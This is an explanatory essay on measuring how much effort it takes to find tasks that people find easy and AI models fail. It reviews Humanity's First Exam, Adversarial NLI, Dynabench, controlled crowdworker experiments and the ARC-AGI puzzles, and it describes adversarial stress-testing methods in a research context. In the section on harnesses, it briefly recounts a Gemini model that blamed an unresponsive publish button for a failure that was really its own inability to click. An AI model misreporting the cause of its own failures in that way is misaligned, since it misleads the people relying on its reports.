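# The rising cost of finding tasks that are easy for humans and that frontier AI models fail

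## How the effort of finding a simple failure is measured

AI models now solve research problems in mathematics but still fail some tasks that most people find trivial. One example comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built at Google. Models are given a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

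People who build benchmarks (tests for AI models) have spent years looking for tasks that are easy for humans and that frontier models fail. They report how models score on the tasks they find but rarely how much effort the search took, so we don't know whether these tasks are getting harder to find. Answering that question requires a few definitions, starting with what counts as a find.

### What counts as a failure

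A task counts as a human-easy failure if a given model gets it wrong, people without special training solve it, and somebody has checked that the answer on file is correct. Kelly and colleagues applied all three conditions, and their results depended heavily on the details of each.

Between May and June 2026, the team ran each new task four times on each of five models and kept the task if any model failed even once. This rule is lenient, and one of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a small, fast model rather than a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at a given date. GPT-5.5, also one of the five, later answered 84.5% of the finished test correctly on a single try, so most of the tasks are not failures of GPT-5.5 in any strong sense. A report of a simple failure therefore means little unless it specifies the model and the number of tries.

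To check that each task was easy for humans, four people who had neither written nor reviewed it tried it with pen and paper, and at least three had to get it right. This is a human-ease bar, the rule a test builder uses to decide that a task counts as easy for people. Of the 315 tasks that reached this stage, 251 cleared the bar. Some of the misses were careless mistakes. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, for example, three of the four raters left a letter out or added one.

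Even a task that looks obvious needs to be tested on people. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about whether the owner of a dirty car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters from home. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is so short, which leaves the car at home. When Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the same question to 10,000 people, 71.5% said drive. That beat 48 of the 53 models, but it is not high for a question with two options. If four people were drawn at random from that population, three or more would answer correctly only about two times in three, so whether the question passed the Google team's bar could depend on which four were drawn.

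A small human panel matters less when the gap between humans and models is large. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested only three people, who averaged 96.1% on its picture tasks, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Three people are enough to show that humans do better on the set as a whole, but not that a typical person would find any particular task easy.

Checking the answers eliminated more tasks than any other filter. Kelly and colleagues had written several altered versions of each task, and their auditors rejected 115 of the remaining 251 task families because a prompt or picture was ambiguous, the recorded answer was wrong, or the altered versions had drifted from the original. Some families were rejected because of their altered versions, so 115 overstates the number of bad originals. The team started with 321 tasks that some model had failed and finished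 with 136.

### From failures to a cost

Discovery cost is the total effort spent on a search divided by the number of verified human-easy failures that come out of it:

discovery cost = (inventing tasks + running models + testing people) ÷ verified failures

Suppose a team spends 40 hours writing tasks, and models get 60 of them wrong. People then try those 60 and confirm that 20 are easy and have a correct answer key. The other 40 are confusing, mislabeled, or hard for people too. The effort is 40 ÷ 20, or 2 hours per confirmed failure.

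If 40 hours of writing tasks produce 60 model errors and people confirm 20 of them, each confirmed failure takes 2 hours. Dividing by all 60 model errors would give 40 minutes, which understates the effort. This mistake matters most when comparing two years. Suppose that a year later, 40 hours produce only 30 model errors, but the writers have become more careful and people again confirm 20. Each confirmed failure still takes 2 hours, but someone who tracked only model errors would conclude that models had become twice as hard to fool.

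The example counts only the writers' time. The raters for *Humanity's First Exam* took a median of about a minute and a half per task, so four raters each trying all 60 tasks would spend roughly 6 hours. Including that time would raise the effort of finding a failure from 2 hours to 2.3. Human testing may add more in other projects. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains a well-known series of puzzle tests, had 400 people try one set of its puzzles on computers.

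Running the models is awkward to include in the total because it usually shows up as a bill, not as hours. Testing five models four times each takes 20 runs per candidate, and the total should include the runs on candidates that the writers discard because the models solve them. A search in which nine out of ten candidates are discarded takes more effort than one in which none are, even if both end with 20 tasks that the models fail.

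Effort can be measured partly in money instead of hours. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes, through a three-week public hackathon, to people who find tasks that frontier models still fail. If entrants submitted 500 tasks that passed checking, the prize money would come to $100 per failure, though this figure would be a poor measure of the unpaid hours entrants spent.

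Two further choices can change the measured effort per failure even if the models stay the same. The first is how many people must solve a task for it to count as easy. If Kelly and colleagues had required all four raters to succeed, they would have kept only 86 of their 136 tasks, and the effort per failure would have been 58% higher for the same work. Yet those 86 tasks were no easier for the models, which averaged 89% on them and 93% on the tasks that only three raters solved. The second choice is to report an average. If the first ten of twenty failures took 5 hours to find and the last ten took 35, the average is 2 hours per failure, but the twenty-first will probably take much longer.

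### Formats, harnesses and saturation

Failures tend to cluster by format, meaning the kind of task a test uses, such as sentence pairs, grid puzzles, games or pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* has 17 kinds of visual task with five items each. On one of them, counting tangled loops, all six models scored zero out of five and the three people got everything right. Thinking of tangled loops was the hard part, and making another picture of them should take very little effort. A search can therefore seem easy for as long as a format lasts, then suddenly become hard when models learn the format and the test's builders have to think of a new one.

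Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them from people. The term also applies to tests of expert knowledge, which often compare models only with each other. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) justified a new set of very hard academic questions by noting that models had passed 90% on popular older tests.

*Humanity's First Exam* was close to saturation when it came out. Task collection ended in July 2026, and by November the five best models were answering 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. Individual raters had scored 90.8% on the original tasks. The paper therefore emphasizes a stricter score, which credits a model with a task only if it gets 16 tries out of 16 right, four on each of four versions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 92.4% on this measure, and the others in the top five range from 80.5% to 86.9%. The stricter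 score shows that these models sometimes fail tasks they can usually do. It's hard to say whether those tasks are still easy for humans by the same standard, because the raters answered each original task once and never saw the altered versions, so nobody knows how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

A model is always tested through a harness, the software that feeds it the task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The harness does almost nothing when a question has a one-line answer, and Kelly and colleagues traced only 5 of 58,752 tries to harness errors. It matters far more when the model has to play a game or operate a computer. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 conference talk, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a Gemini model that was running a small online shop and complained in a blog post about an unresponsive publish button, when in fact the model couldn't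 click properly. An outsider may struggle to tell whether the model in such a case misjudged the screen or the harness gave it a poor view of the screen. The distinction affects the count of model failures, because a failure that disappears when somebody rewrites the harness may not have been the model's.

### Why the figure might matter

Benchmark scores don't measure how much effort it takes to find a simple task that models fail, because test builders select for failure. They write tasks, discard the ones that models solve, and publish the rest, so a new test is almost certain to produce low scores. Kelly and colleagues say they chose their tasks to expose blind spots, which makes the tasks a poor sample of everyday questions. When the best model scores 10.6% on a set of pictures, it may be because such pictures are common or because the builders tried a hundred other ideas first, and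 only a record of the search would show which.

In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, gave what he called an observational definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said AGI has arrived when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. As long as the foundation, or humanity in general, can still find such problems, he said, AGI has not arrived.

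The foundation also has a more theoretical definition, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Applying that definition requires measuring learning efficiency. The observational definition requires only that people keep looking for failures, and it sets no limit on how long they look. By this definition, AGI is absent whether a teenager can find a failure over lunch or a funded team needs a year to find one. Discovery cost measures that difference in effort.

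Measuring the effort of finding a simple failure might also help with a disagreement about where AI is heading. People commonly call AI's uneven abilities "jagged", after a diagram in which the line between what models can and can't do zigzags through tasks that seem equally hard to people.

Some people expect AI's uneven ability to be a passing stage. Toner, who doubts it, describes the usual versions of this view: the gaps will have closed by the time AI can replace any remote worker, or AI will take over AI research and fix its remaining weaknesses. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to expect something similar. He predicts human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

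The rival view is that AI abilities will remain uneven even as they improve. Toner's main reasons are that training works best where a computer can check the answer, and that some jobs depend on knowledge that can't be given to a model as text. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that making models bigger need not remove the gaps if training keeps favoring some abilities over others.

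Toner adds that AI's abilities could stay uneven even if it eventually beats people at most or all things. The two camps can therefore agree on where AI will end up but disagree about how it will get there, so a trend over several years is more useful here than any single test result. Roughly, if the gaps are closing, simple failures should be taking more effort to find, and if the gaps persist or move around, the effort need not rise much.

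No one keeps an official series on the effort needed to find a failure, and even a careful paper leaves out most of that effort. Kelly and colleagues report how many tasks each filter removed, how long raters took, and the months in which the team wrote the tasks. They don't report the hours spent writing, the number of candidates that every model solved, or the money spent, so each of their 136 verified failures could have taken twenty minutes or two days to find.

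Evidence of this effort has to come from whatever test builders happened to record as they worked, such as what they paid their writers, how many attempts an accepted example took, how many testers they hired, and how much the checkers rejected. One of the most detailed records comes from crowdworkers whose job was to write pairs of sentences that would fool a language model.

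## Adversarial NLI: crowdworkers against three successive language models

For *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina paid crowdworkers to fool a language model, then repeated the process twice with stronger models trained partly on what the workers had written. The paper reports how many attempts and how many seconds each success took, which makes it the earliest clear series of measurements of the effort needed to find a simple failure.

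Google released BERT in 2018, and Facebook released RoBERTa in 2019. Both models are now long outdated. They could sort texts into categories but couldn't hold a conversation. Even so, BERT did so well on GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, that researchers soon had to build a harder replacement. Nie and colleagues wanted a test that would last longer, so they proposed to keep collecting new examples written to fool whichever model was currently best.

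### The task and the procedure

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage, called the context, and a sentence, called the hypothesis. It then decides whether, given the context, the hypothesis is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral).

In one example from the third round, the context is a news report about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. The hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The writer labeled this as definitely correct, because lampposts don't typically move, and two other people agreed. The model answered "neutral".

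The method is called adversarial data collection: paying people to write examples that a live model gets wrong and other people get right. Each round went like this:

1. A writer on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, receives a context and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The model labels the pair immediately, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each of the three labels.
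3. If the model was right, the writer tries again with the same context and label, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, the writer explains why it might have been fooled.
4. Two other people check each pair that fooled the model, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. The pair counts as a verified failure only if two checkers side with the writer.
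5. The researchers train a new model on the collected pairs, including those the old model got right, and start the next round against it.

Step 4 is the test of whether a question is easy for humans, and it sets a fairly low bar. It shows that people agree on the answer, which is a bit different from showing that most people would find the question easy.

Writers earned a bonus for every verified failure, and the researchers raised the pay as the rounds got harder.

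### The cost of each failure

The verified error rate is the share of submitted examples that the model got wrong and that other people confirmed as correctly labeled. Dividing 1 by this rate gives the number of examples written per verified failure. In round 1 the rate was 18.33%, so writers produced about 5.5 examples for each verified failure.

| Round and texts | Verified error rate | Examples per verified failure | Mean tries | Mean time (seconds) |
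|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Wikipedia | 18.33% | 5.5 | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2, Wikipedia | 8.07% | 12.4 | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3, all texts | 8.60% | 11.6 | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 6.92% | 14.5 | 7.4 | 337 |

Finding a model failure took more effort in round 2 than in round 1 on every measure. The number of examples per failure more than doubled, and the time per failure rose by 78%.

After that, the effort needed to find a failure kept rising when measured in examples but leveled off when measured in time. On Wikipedia texts, writers in round 3 needed 17% more examples per failure than in round 2, but 5% less time, because they were working faster. Dividing the mean time by the mean number of tries gives 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 46 on the Wikipedia texts in round 3. Nie and colleagues don't explain the speed-up, but practice and better pay are the obvious candidates.

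The table's round 1 figures, 3.4 tries and 5.5 examples per failure, differ because writers stopped trying once the model was wrong, whether or not the checkers later accepted the example. Before checking, the round 1 model got 29.68% of examples wrong, or about one in 3.4, but the checkers accepted only 62% of those errors. In round 2, the model got 16.59% wrong and the checkers accepted 49% of the errors.

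As the model improved, more of its apparent mistakes were cases where the checkers didn't agree with the writer, so some of the extra effort came from disagreement between people rather than from the model being harder to fool. Between the first two rounds, the effort needed to find a verified failure rose by 127%, compared with 79% for a raw model error.

The failures that survived seem to have stayed about as clear as before. Agreement between the writers and the first two checkers on the examples kept for testing fell from 0.72 in round 1 to 0.68 in round 3, on a scale (Fleiss' kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An older NLI dataset whose writers weren't trying to fool a model scored 0.70.

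### New texts lowered the cost

For round 3, the researchers added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages. This made the model easier to fool, even though it had more training than its predecessor.

The all-texts figure in the table understates the effect of the new texts because it includes the Wikipedia examples. About four-fifths of the round 3 examples used the new texts, and the sizes of the two sets imply a verified error rate of roughly 9.0% on those alone. That is about 11 examples per failure, compared with 14.5 on Wikipedia in the same round and 12.4 against the weaker round 2 model, an early case of new material making failures easier to find. Because the researchers changed the material in round 3, the overall figures for rounds 2 and 3 make the models' progress against the crowdworkers appear to have stalled.

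The writers' tricks changed with the texts. Nie and colleagues sorted 500 verified failures from each round by the kind of reasoning involved. Numbers, mostly dates and ages, played a part in 38% of the failures in round 1, 32% in round 2 and fewer than 20% in round 3. Most Wikipedia articles have dates in the first line, so it was easy to write a hypothesis about someone's age. Some round 3 texts, such as a story about a goose on a rugby field, offered fewer dates and ages, and writers relied more on word meanings and ordinary inferences.

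### What else changed between rounds

Several other things changed when a better model replaced BERT, so the model may not account for the whole increase from 5.5 to 12.4 examples.

One difference between the rounds was the cap on tries, which rose from five per context in round 1 to ten in round 2. In round 1, a context that might have needed seven tries was recorded as five. Raising the cap increases the mean number of tries, and it probably lowers the error rate too, because more of the attempts go into contexts that are hard to exploit.

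The number of models also changed between rounds. Round 1 used a single BERT model. Rounds 2 and 3 used a group of RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points, and the system picked one at random each turn. A writer who had nearly fooled one model might therefore face a different one on the next try. The researchers did this to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model, but it could also make failures take more attempts to find, even if no individual model had improved.

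The round 2 models were also trained on an additional fact-checking dataset and the round 1 examples, so their training data already included many of the crowdworkers' favorite tricks. This kind of training helped, but models still failed often. A RoBERTa model trained on examples from all three rounds scored 73.8% on the round 1 test, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3, compared with 33% for guessing.

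The best comparison in the study is probably between rounds 2 and 3 on Wikipedia texts alone. The cap, the source of the texts and the basic model design were the same, and the main difference was that the later models had trained on more adversarial examples. The writers' pay and experience may still have differed. Writers needed 17% more examples but slightly less time to fool the models in round 3, a much weaker trend than the doubling between rounds 1 and 2. Properly separating the effects of the model and the writers requires experiments that hold one of them fixed.

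### Dynabench and its prediction

Facebook turned the procedure into a public website, Dynabench, in September 2020. Volunteers and paid workers could try to fool current models on several tasks, including NLI, question answering and hate speech detection. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argued that how easily people can fool a system is a better indicator of its quality than a score on a fixed test.

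In *Dynabench*, the platform's creators, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), conceded that dynamic benchmarks are expensive because many attempts don't fool the model and people have to check the ones that do. Creating and checking an Adversarial NLI example had cost about $1.00 on average, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two older NLI datasets collected without a model to fool. They expected this cost to rise over successive rounds as models became more robust. They also predicted that linguists who specialize in probing models' weak spots would become essential, since crowdworkers were already finding the job harder.

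The $1.00 figure is an average over the whole project, so it can't show whether the dollar cost was rising. A rise would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers deliberately raised the pay from round to round.

A fourth NLI round, against two models with different designs, had begun by the time the paper came out. Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 33.24% for NLI. This can't be an average over all four rounds, because the fourth had added only about 1,000 examples to the roughly 169,000 from the first three. Even if every new example had been a verified failure, the overall rate would have been about 10%. The two papers' rates must measure different things, so the 33.24% shouldn't be treated as a fourth point in the series or as evidence that failures had become much easier to find.

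Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs benchmarks for machine learning. At the handover, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. MLCommons planned to use it to host contests on dataset quality, in addition to tracking how hard models are to fool. The working group in charge lists finding a sustainable funding model among its goals on its page, *Data-centric ML*.

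Cost seems to have been a problem for the approach generally. *YourBench* (2025), a paper on generating tests automatically, credits Dynabench with showing that new examples can expose failures in a model that has adapted to a fixed test, but describes this kind of human-run collection as expensive and slow to scale.

### Current models on the old examples

Companies that release large language models have mostly ignored Adversarial NLI. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3's 2020 release paper was the only one for a major model to report any NLI score. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral models, and none scored above 70% on the third round.

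More recent results are better but uneven. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models on all three rounds in November 2026. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, averaged 77.9% on a subset of the examples. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 75.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its reasoning switched off scored 57.7%, barely above the original RoBERTa model's 56.1%. However, RoBERTa had been trained on the dataset's own examples, while the newer models answered without such training. The comparison did not include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the best score available today may well be higher.

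The test is therefore not saturated after seven years, at least for the models in this comparison. Individual checkers matched the writer's label on only 84% to 86% of examples, so 100% was never a realistic target. That range probably overstates human accuracy, since an example got into the test only if most of its checkers agreed. Grok 4.7 scores perhaps 7 points below a typical checker.

Some of the remaining errors aren't really failures either. One hypothesis in the dataset gives the ages of two films with the same title, from 1978 and 2004, as 41 and 15 years. The label is "definitely correct", which was right in 2019 but is wrong now. Another item describes a man who gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers called this a contradiction. A logician would call it an entailment, but a model that gave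 that answer would be marked wrong.

More importantly, the crowdworkers chose those sentences for fooling BERT and RoBERTa, and a current model may have different weaknesses. To extend the series in the table, someone would have to count how many attempts writers need to fool a current model.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide indirect evidence of what such a count would show. They had two other language models write NLI pairs based on recent Wikipedia text, without trying to fool any model, and kept the pairs where human volunteers agreed with the intended label. On the 148 pairs written to avoid giveaway words, such as a "not" that hints at a contradiction, the eight models they tested made between 3 and 10 mistakes each. That is one mistake in every 15 to 49 pairs, and the low end is close to the 14.5 pairs per mistake that paid crowdworkers needed on Wikipedia texts in 2019. Most of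 the pairs were labeled by only one volunteer, so a few of the mistakes may be labeling errors. Still, people trying to fool these models, with live feedback and ten tries per passage, could presumably do it in fewer attempts.

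## Controlled experiments on who is improving, the model or the people

If writers need more attempts to fool a newer model, the model may have improved, or the writers may have become tired, careless or bored. The Adversarial NLI figures don't separate these explanations, because the researchers changed the pay and the rules along with the model. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups ran experiments that held more of these conditions fixed. Their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but their designs still help separate changes in a model from changes in the people trying to fool it.

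### Twenty rounds with a fixed model

Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the longest of these experiments. Their writers did the same sentence-writing task as in Adversarial NLI. The researchers collected 20 rounds of 550 examples under each of three conditions, which ran in parallel with separate pools of workers:

- Some writers had no model to fool and simply wrote examples.
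- Some tried to fool a model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- Some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on the examples collected so far.

The study started with a RoBERTa model already trained on three large datasets for the task. It used only ten paragraphs. In *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (2022), Kiela, a co-author, explained that this small number made 20 rounds affordable and gave the team some hope of reaching saturation. It also let experts write a separate test that covered the paragraphs broadly.

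The share of examples that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant over the 20 rounds, while the share that fooled the retrained model fell. The paper gives these rates only on a chart, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

The fixed model works as a control because it can't improve, so any change in how often writers fooled it would have to come from the writers or the material. A decline could come from fatigue or a shortage of new ideas about the same ten paragraphs, while an increase would probably come from writers learning the model's weaknesses. Their success rate neither fell nor rose, so these effects were either small or roughly canceled out. The writers facing the retrained model worked on the same paragraphs over the same period, so the same effects should have applied to them. Retraining is therefore the best explanation for their falling success.

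The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

effect of the model ≈ change against the retrained model − change against the fixed model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of successful examples falls from 30% to 15% against the retrained model and from 30% to 27% against the fixed one. Of the 15-percentage-point drop, 3 points would have happened without retraining, so about 12 come from the model's improvement. Without the fixed model for comparison, researchers could mistakenly attribute all 15 points to that improvement.

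On the experts' test, models trained on examples from the retrained condition made 26% fewer errors than models trained on examples from writers who weren't trying to fool a model. This also suggests that the retrained model had learned more than the answers to its own past mistakes, at least for these ten paragraphs.

Ten paragraphs is a very narrow range of text, though. By the end, each condition had 11,000 examples, or about 1,100 per paragraph, and the retrained model had been trained on most of its own set before the last round began. That much training on one paragraph should make a model hard to fool about it, but may not make it hard to fool about an eleventh. Performance on new text is what matters for frontier models, since people looking for failures can pick any subject. The fresh texts in Adversarial NLI's third round made failures easier to find again.

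The rate against the fixed model could have stayed steady even if the writers had stopped finding new kinds of failure after the first few rounds. A writer who discovers that a model is bad with negation can use the same trick a hundred times if nobody retrains the model. Against the retrained model, the trick stops working once the model learns it. The control therefore measures the effort of getting one more wrong answer, which may be much less than the effort of finding a new weakness.

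### One procedure, three models

The retrained model improved by training on examples written to fool it. In an earlier experiment, *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran the same procedure against three models of increasing strength, none of which had trained on the failures that people found.

The questions tested reading comprehension. A writer on Mechanical Turk read a passage, asked a question about it and highlighted the words that answered it. The model then picked out its own answer from the passage. If the two answers scored above 40% on a standard measure of word overlap, the model won and the writer tried again. Writers earned $2.00 per task, and each task called for up to five questions that beat the model.

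The three models were BiDAF, which used an older design, and BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where they scored 77.5%, 90.3% and 93.6% on word overlap. The researchers collected 12,000 successful questions against each model. They also gave some of the questions to three other people and counted a question as answerable if at least one of them gave a matching answer.

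| Model | Questions that beat it | Of those, answerable by others | Questions per answerable success | Mean time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 1.9 | 552 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 2.5 | 722 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 2.8 | 686 |

The fourth column is 1 divided by the product of the two percentages. By this measure, an answerable failure took 44% more questions against RoBERTa than against BiDAF. The time per success rose only from BiDAF to BERT. If writers produced the full five questions per task, each success took about 110 seconds against BiDAF, 144 against BERT and 137 against RoBERTa. Adversarial NLI's last two rounds had the same pattern on Wikipedia texts, with attempts still rising while time fell slightly.

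"At least one of three" is a lenient test of whether a question is easy for humans, and the questions did become harder for people. When Bartolo and colleagues picked one of the three people at random for each question, that person's answer overlapped with the writer's by an average of 78.5% on the BiDAF questions and 73.7% on the RoBERTa questions. A stricter test would probably have made the cost rise more steeply.

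The researchers also tested all three kinds of model on the questions that BiDAF had failed. Every model faced the same questions, so changes in the writers could not affect this comparison. The original BiDAF got none exactly right, by construction. A fresh copy, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, got 11.6%, so some of the failures were quirks of a single training run. BERT got 46.4% and RoBERTa 48.9%, compared with 62.6% for a person. The large improvement from BiDAF to BERT and the small one from BERT to RoBERTa match the changes in the writers' success, so the models probably caused most of those changes.

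The writers made up for a surprising amount of RoBERTa's improvement by changing what they asked, so new failures became harder to find more slowly than old ones disappeared. If they had kept asking RoBERTa the kinds of question that worked on BiDAF, about 59% of their questions would have beaten BiDAF. RoBERTa would have answered nearly half of those, so roughly a third of all their questions would have beaten RoBERTa, plus a few that only RoBERTa gets wrong. In fact 44% did. The estimate is rough, partly because an exact match is a stricter standard than the one that decided who won, but the writers' questions did change. The ones that beat RoBERTa reused fewer phrases from the passage than ordinary SQuAD questions, and questions written against a model generally relied more on paraphrase, comparison and combining separate facts.

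The design's weak point is how it controls for differences between writers. Bartolo and colleagues ran the three collections as separate experiments and don't say whether they assigned writers to models at random. Every writer also practiced against BiDAF during screening, which may have given them an advantage against that model in particular.

### Random assignment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They mainly wanted to know whether adversarial examples make good training data (for questions from other sources, they usually didn't), but the design is also relevant to the cost of finding questions that models fail. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups used the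 same Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Writers with a model to fool got another $0.15 each time they succeeded.

ELECTRA was slightly better than BERT on ordinary questions, answering 74.2% exactly right against 73.1%, but it was easier to fool. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, and the final datasets contain 13,590 that fooled BERT (about 27%) and 17,468 that fooled ELECTRA (about 35%). Writers therefore needed about 3.7 questions per failure for BERT and 2.9 for ELECTRA, and each failure cost roughly 70 cents and 58 cents in wages, respectively. These are approximate figures for raw model errors, because the team threw out the work of unreliable writers and had other people check only about a fifth of the questions.

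Random assignment makes it unlikely that ELECTRA simply faced better writers. A model with a one-point lead on a benchmark evidently isn't always harder to fool, and the effort needed to fool two models with nearly the same score can differ by a quarter or more. In a series of models released over several years, a drop in effort from one model to the next could therefore be a peculiarity of one model rather than a reversal of the trend.

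The group with no model offers a rough check on motivation. Kaushik and colleagues took passages on which someone had fooled BERT and compared a random selection of questions from writers who were trying to fool it with questions from writers who weren't. BERT got 29.6% of the first set exactly right and 32.5% of the second. With about 1,100 questions in each set, a gap that small could be chance. If anything, the choice of passages should have exaggerated the gap, because each had already produced a question that fooled BERT.

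So a bonus that could double a writer's pay may have done little to make the questions harder. These workers spent only two or three minutes on five questions in the pilot studies, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of motivation on longer tasks. More money might matter a lot for people who spend an hour on each attempt. But a slight drop in crowdworkers' motivation is probably not the main reason for a doubling in the number of attempts.

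### Practice can hide a rising cost

Skill may matter more than motivation. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe trying to fool a question-answering model on Dynabench for a competition. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, and the model stayed the same throughout.

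One person working alone wrote about half of the 100 questions over four sessions. None of this person's questions fooled the model in the first session, but 44%, 50% and 61% did in the next three. The model never changed, so practice is the obvious explanation for the improvement. Romero Diaz and colleagues kept notes on what worked. For example, they learned that the model tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a TV show's plot, and the model left out part of it.

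The evidence is thin, as the three of them acknowledge. The solo sessions produced 43 clear-cut results, of which 21 were successes. Counts of 0 out of 4, 4 out of 9, 6 out of 12 and 11 out of 18 would fit the published percentages, and a few lucky questions could produce a trend like that. Pairs of annotators showed no clear trend, with success rates of 57% to 62% across their four sessions, although the pairs weren't always the same people.

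The annotators could also skip passages that looked unpromising, and they didn't record how many they skipped. Part of the solo writer's improvement may therefore have come from choosing better passages, and the success rate doesn't account for the time that takes. Over the four sessions, the solo writer averaged nearly 26 minutes per success. The paper doesn't break this down by session, so the time per success may have stayed the same even as the success rate rose.

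Still, even a modest learning effect could distort a record of how many questions it takes to find a failure. Against an unchanged model, the solo writer's rise from 44% to 61% would reduce the number of questions per failure from 2.27 to 1.64. If a stronger model arrived at the same time, and a writer of any given skill needed 35% more questions to make it fail (about the gap between BiDAF and RoBERTa before checking for answerability), the practiced writer would need 1.64 × 1.35, or 2.21, questions per failure, compared with 2.27 originally.

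The model became 35% harder to fool, but the writer improved by just enough to hide this in the totals, where the figure only went from 2.27 to 2.21. A writer who learned more slowly would have made the same model look slightly harder to fool, and one who was getting tired would have made it look harder to fool than it was. Software that suggests questions can also help people fool a model, so better tools could hide a rise in difficulty just as practice can.

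The distortion is probably larger in records that span several years, because people who build one test after another learn how models fail and read about the failures that others have found. The cost could stay flat even if models became much harder to fool, as long as the people looking for failures improved at a similar pace. A rising cost is stronger evidence that models have improved, because practice tends to lower the cost.

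Practice also affects which failures people find. Romero Diaz and colleagues thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real situations. The "full location" trick worked partly because the model had learned to give the shortest answer that would score well. An experienced writer may keep exploiting the same quirk. If so, the falling cost is weak evidence of how many different simple tasks the model would fail.

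### The missing repeat

The strongest models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. No well-known study has repeated the fixed-model control with frontier models from 2025 or 2026, though somebody may have done so on a small scale or inside a company. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) say that large language models attracted more people to adversarial question writing but are much harder to defeat. That fits a rising cost, but it doesn't measure how much of the rise remains after allowing for changes in the writers.

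Repeating the experiment wouldn't require new methods. Researchers could randomly assign writers to an old model or a new one, keep the subjects and pay the same, and have other people check the answers. They would also need to use the old model again in later years, which is easiest if they have their own copy, because the maker of a commercial model may update or withdraw it.

The data from the 20-round experiment are still available on Hugging Face's *dadc-limit-nli* page, with a separate file for each of the three conditions and the examples marked by round. Running a current model on them would show whether the later examples are still harder than the early ones. As with the old Adversarial NLI examples, it wouldn't show how many attempts a person would need to fool that model.

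## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles, 2019 to 2026

The crowdworkers in these experiments could write a question in a minute or two and see at once whether the model had failed. Building a test that frontier models keep failing takes much longer. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzle test now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Both tests use the same format, so they give some idea of how hard it was to keep finding easy puzzles that models failed, as models went from solving few of the puzzles to outscoring the average person.

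### How a grid puzzle works

A puzzle usually starts with two to five pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives "objects fall down" as a typical rule from the first test. In a puzzle with that rule, the first pair of grids might show a blue square near the top of the input and on the bottom row of the output. In the second pair, a red bar and a green bar both drop to the bottom. In the third, one shape starts directly above another and ends up resting on it. The solver then gets a new grid with four shapes at different heights. Most people would quickly see that each shape falls until it hits the floor or another shape, and draw the result. Every cell has to be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

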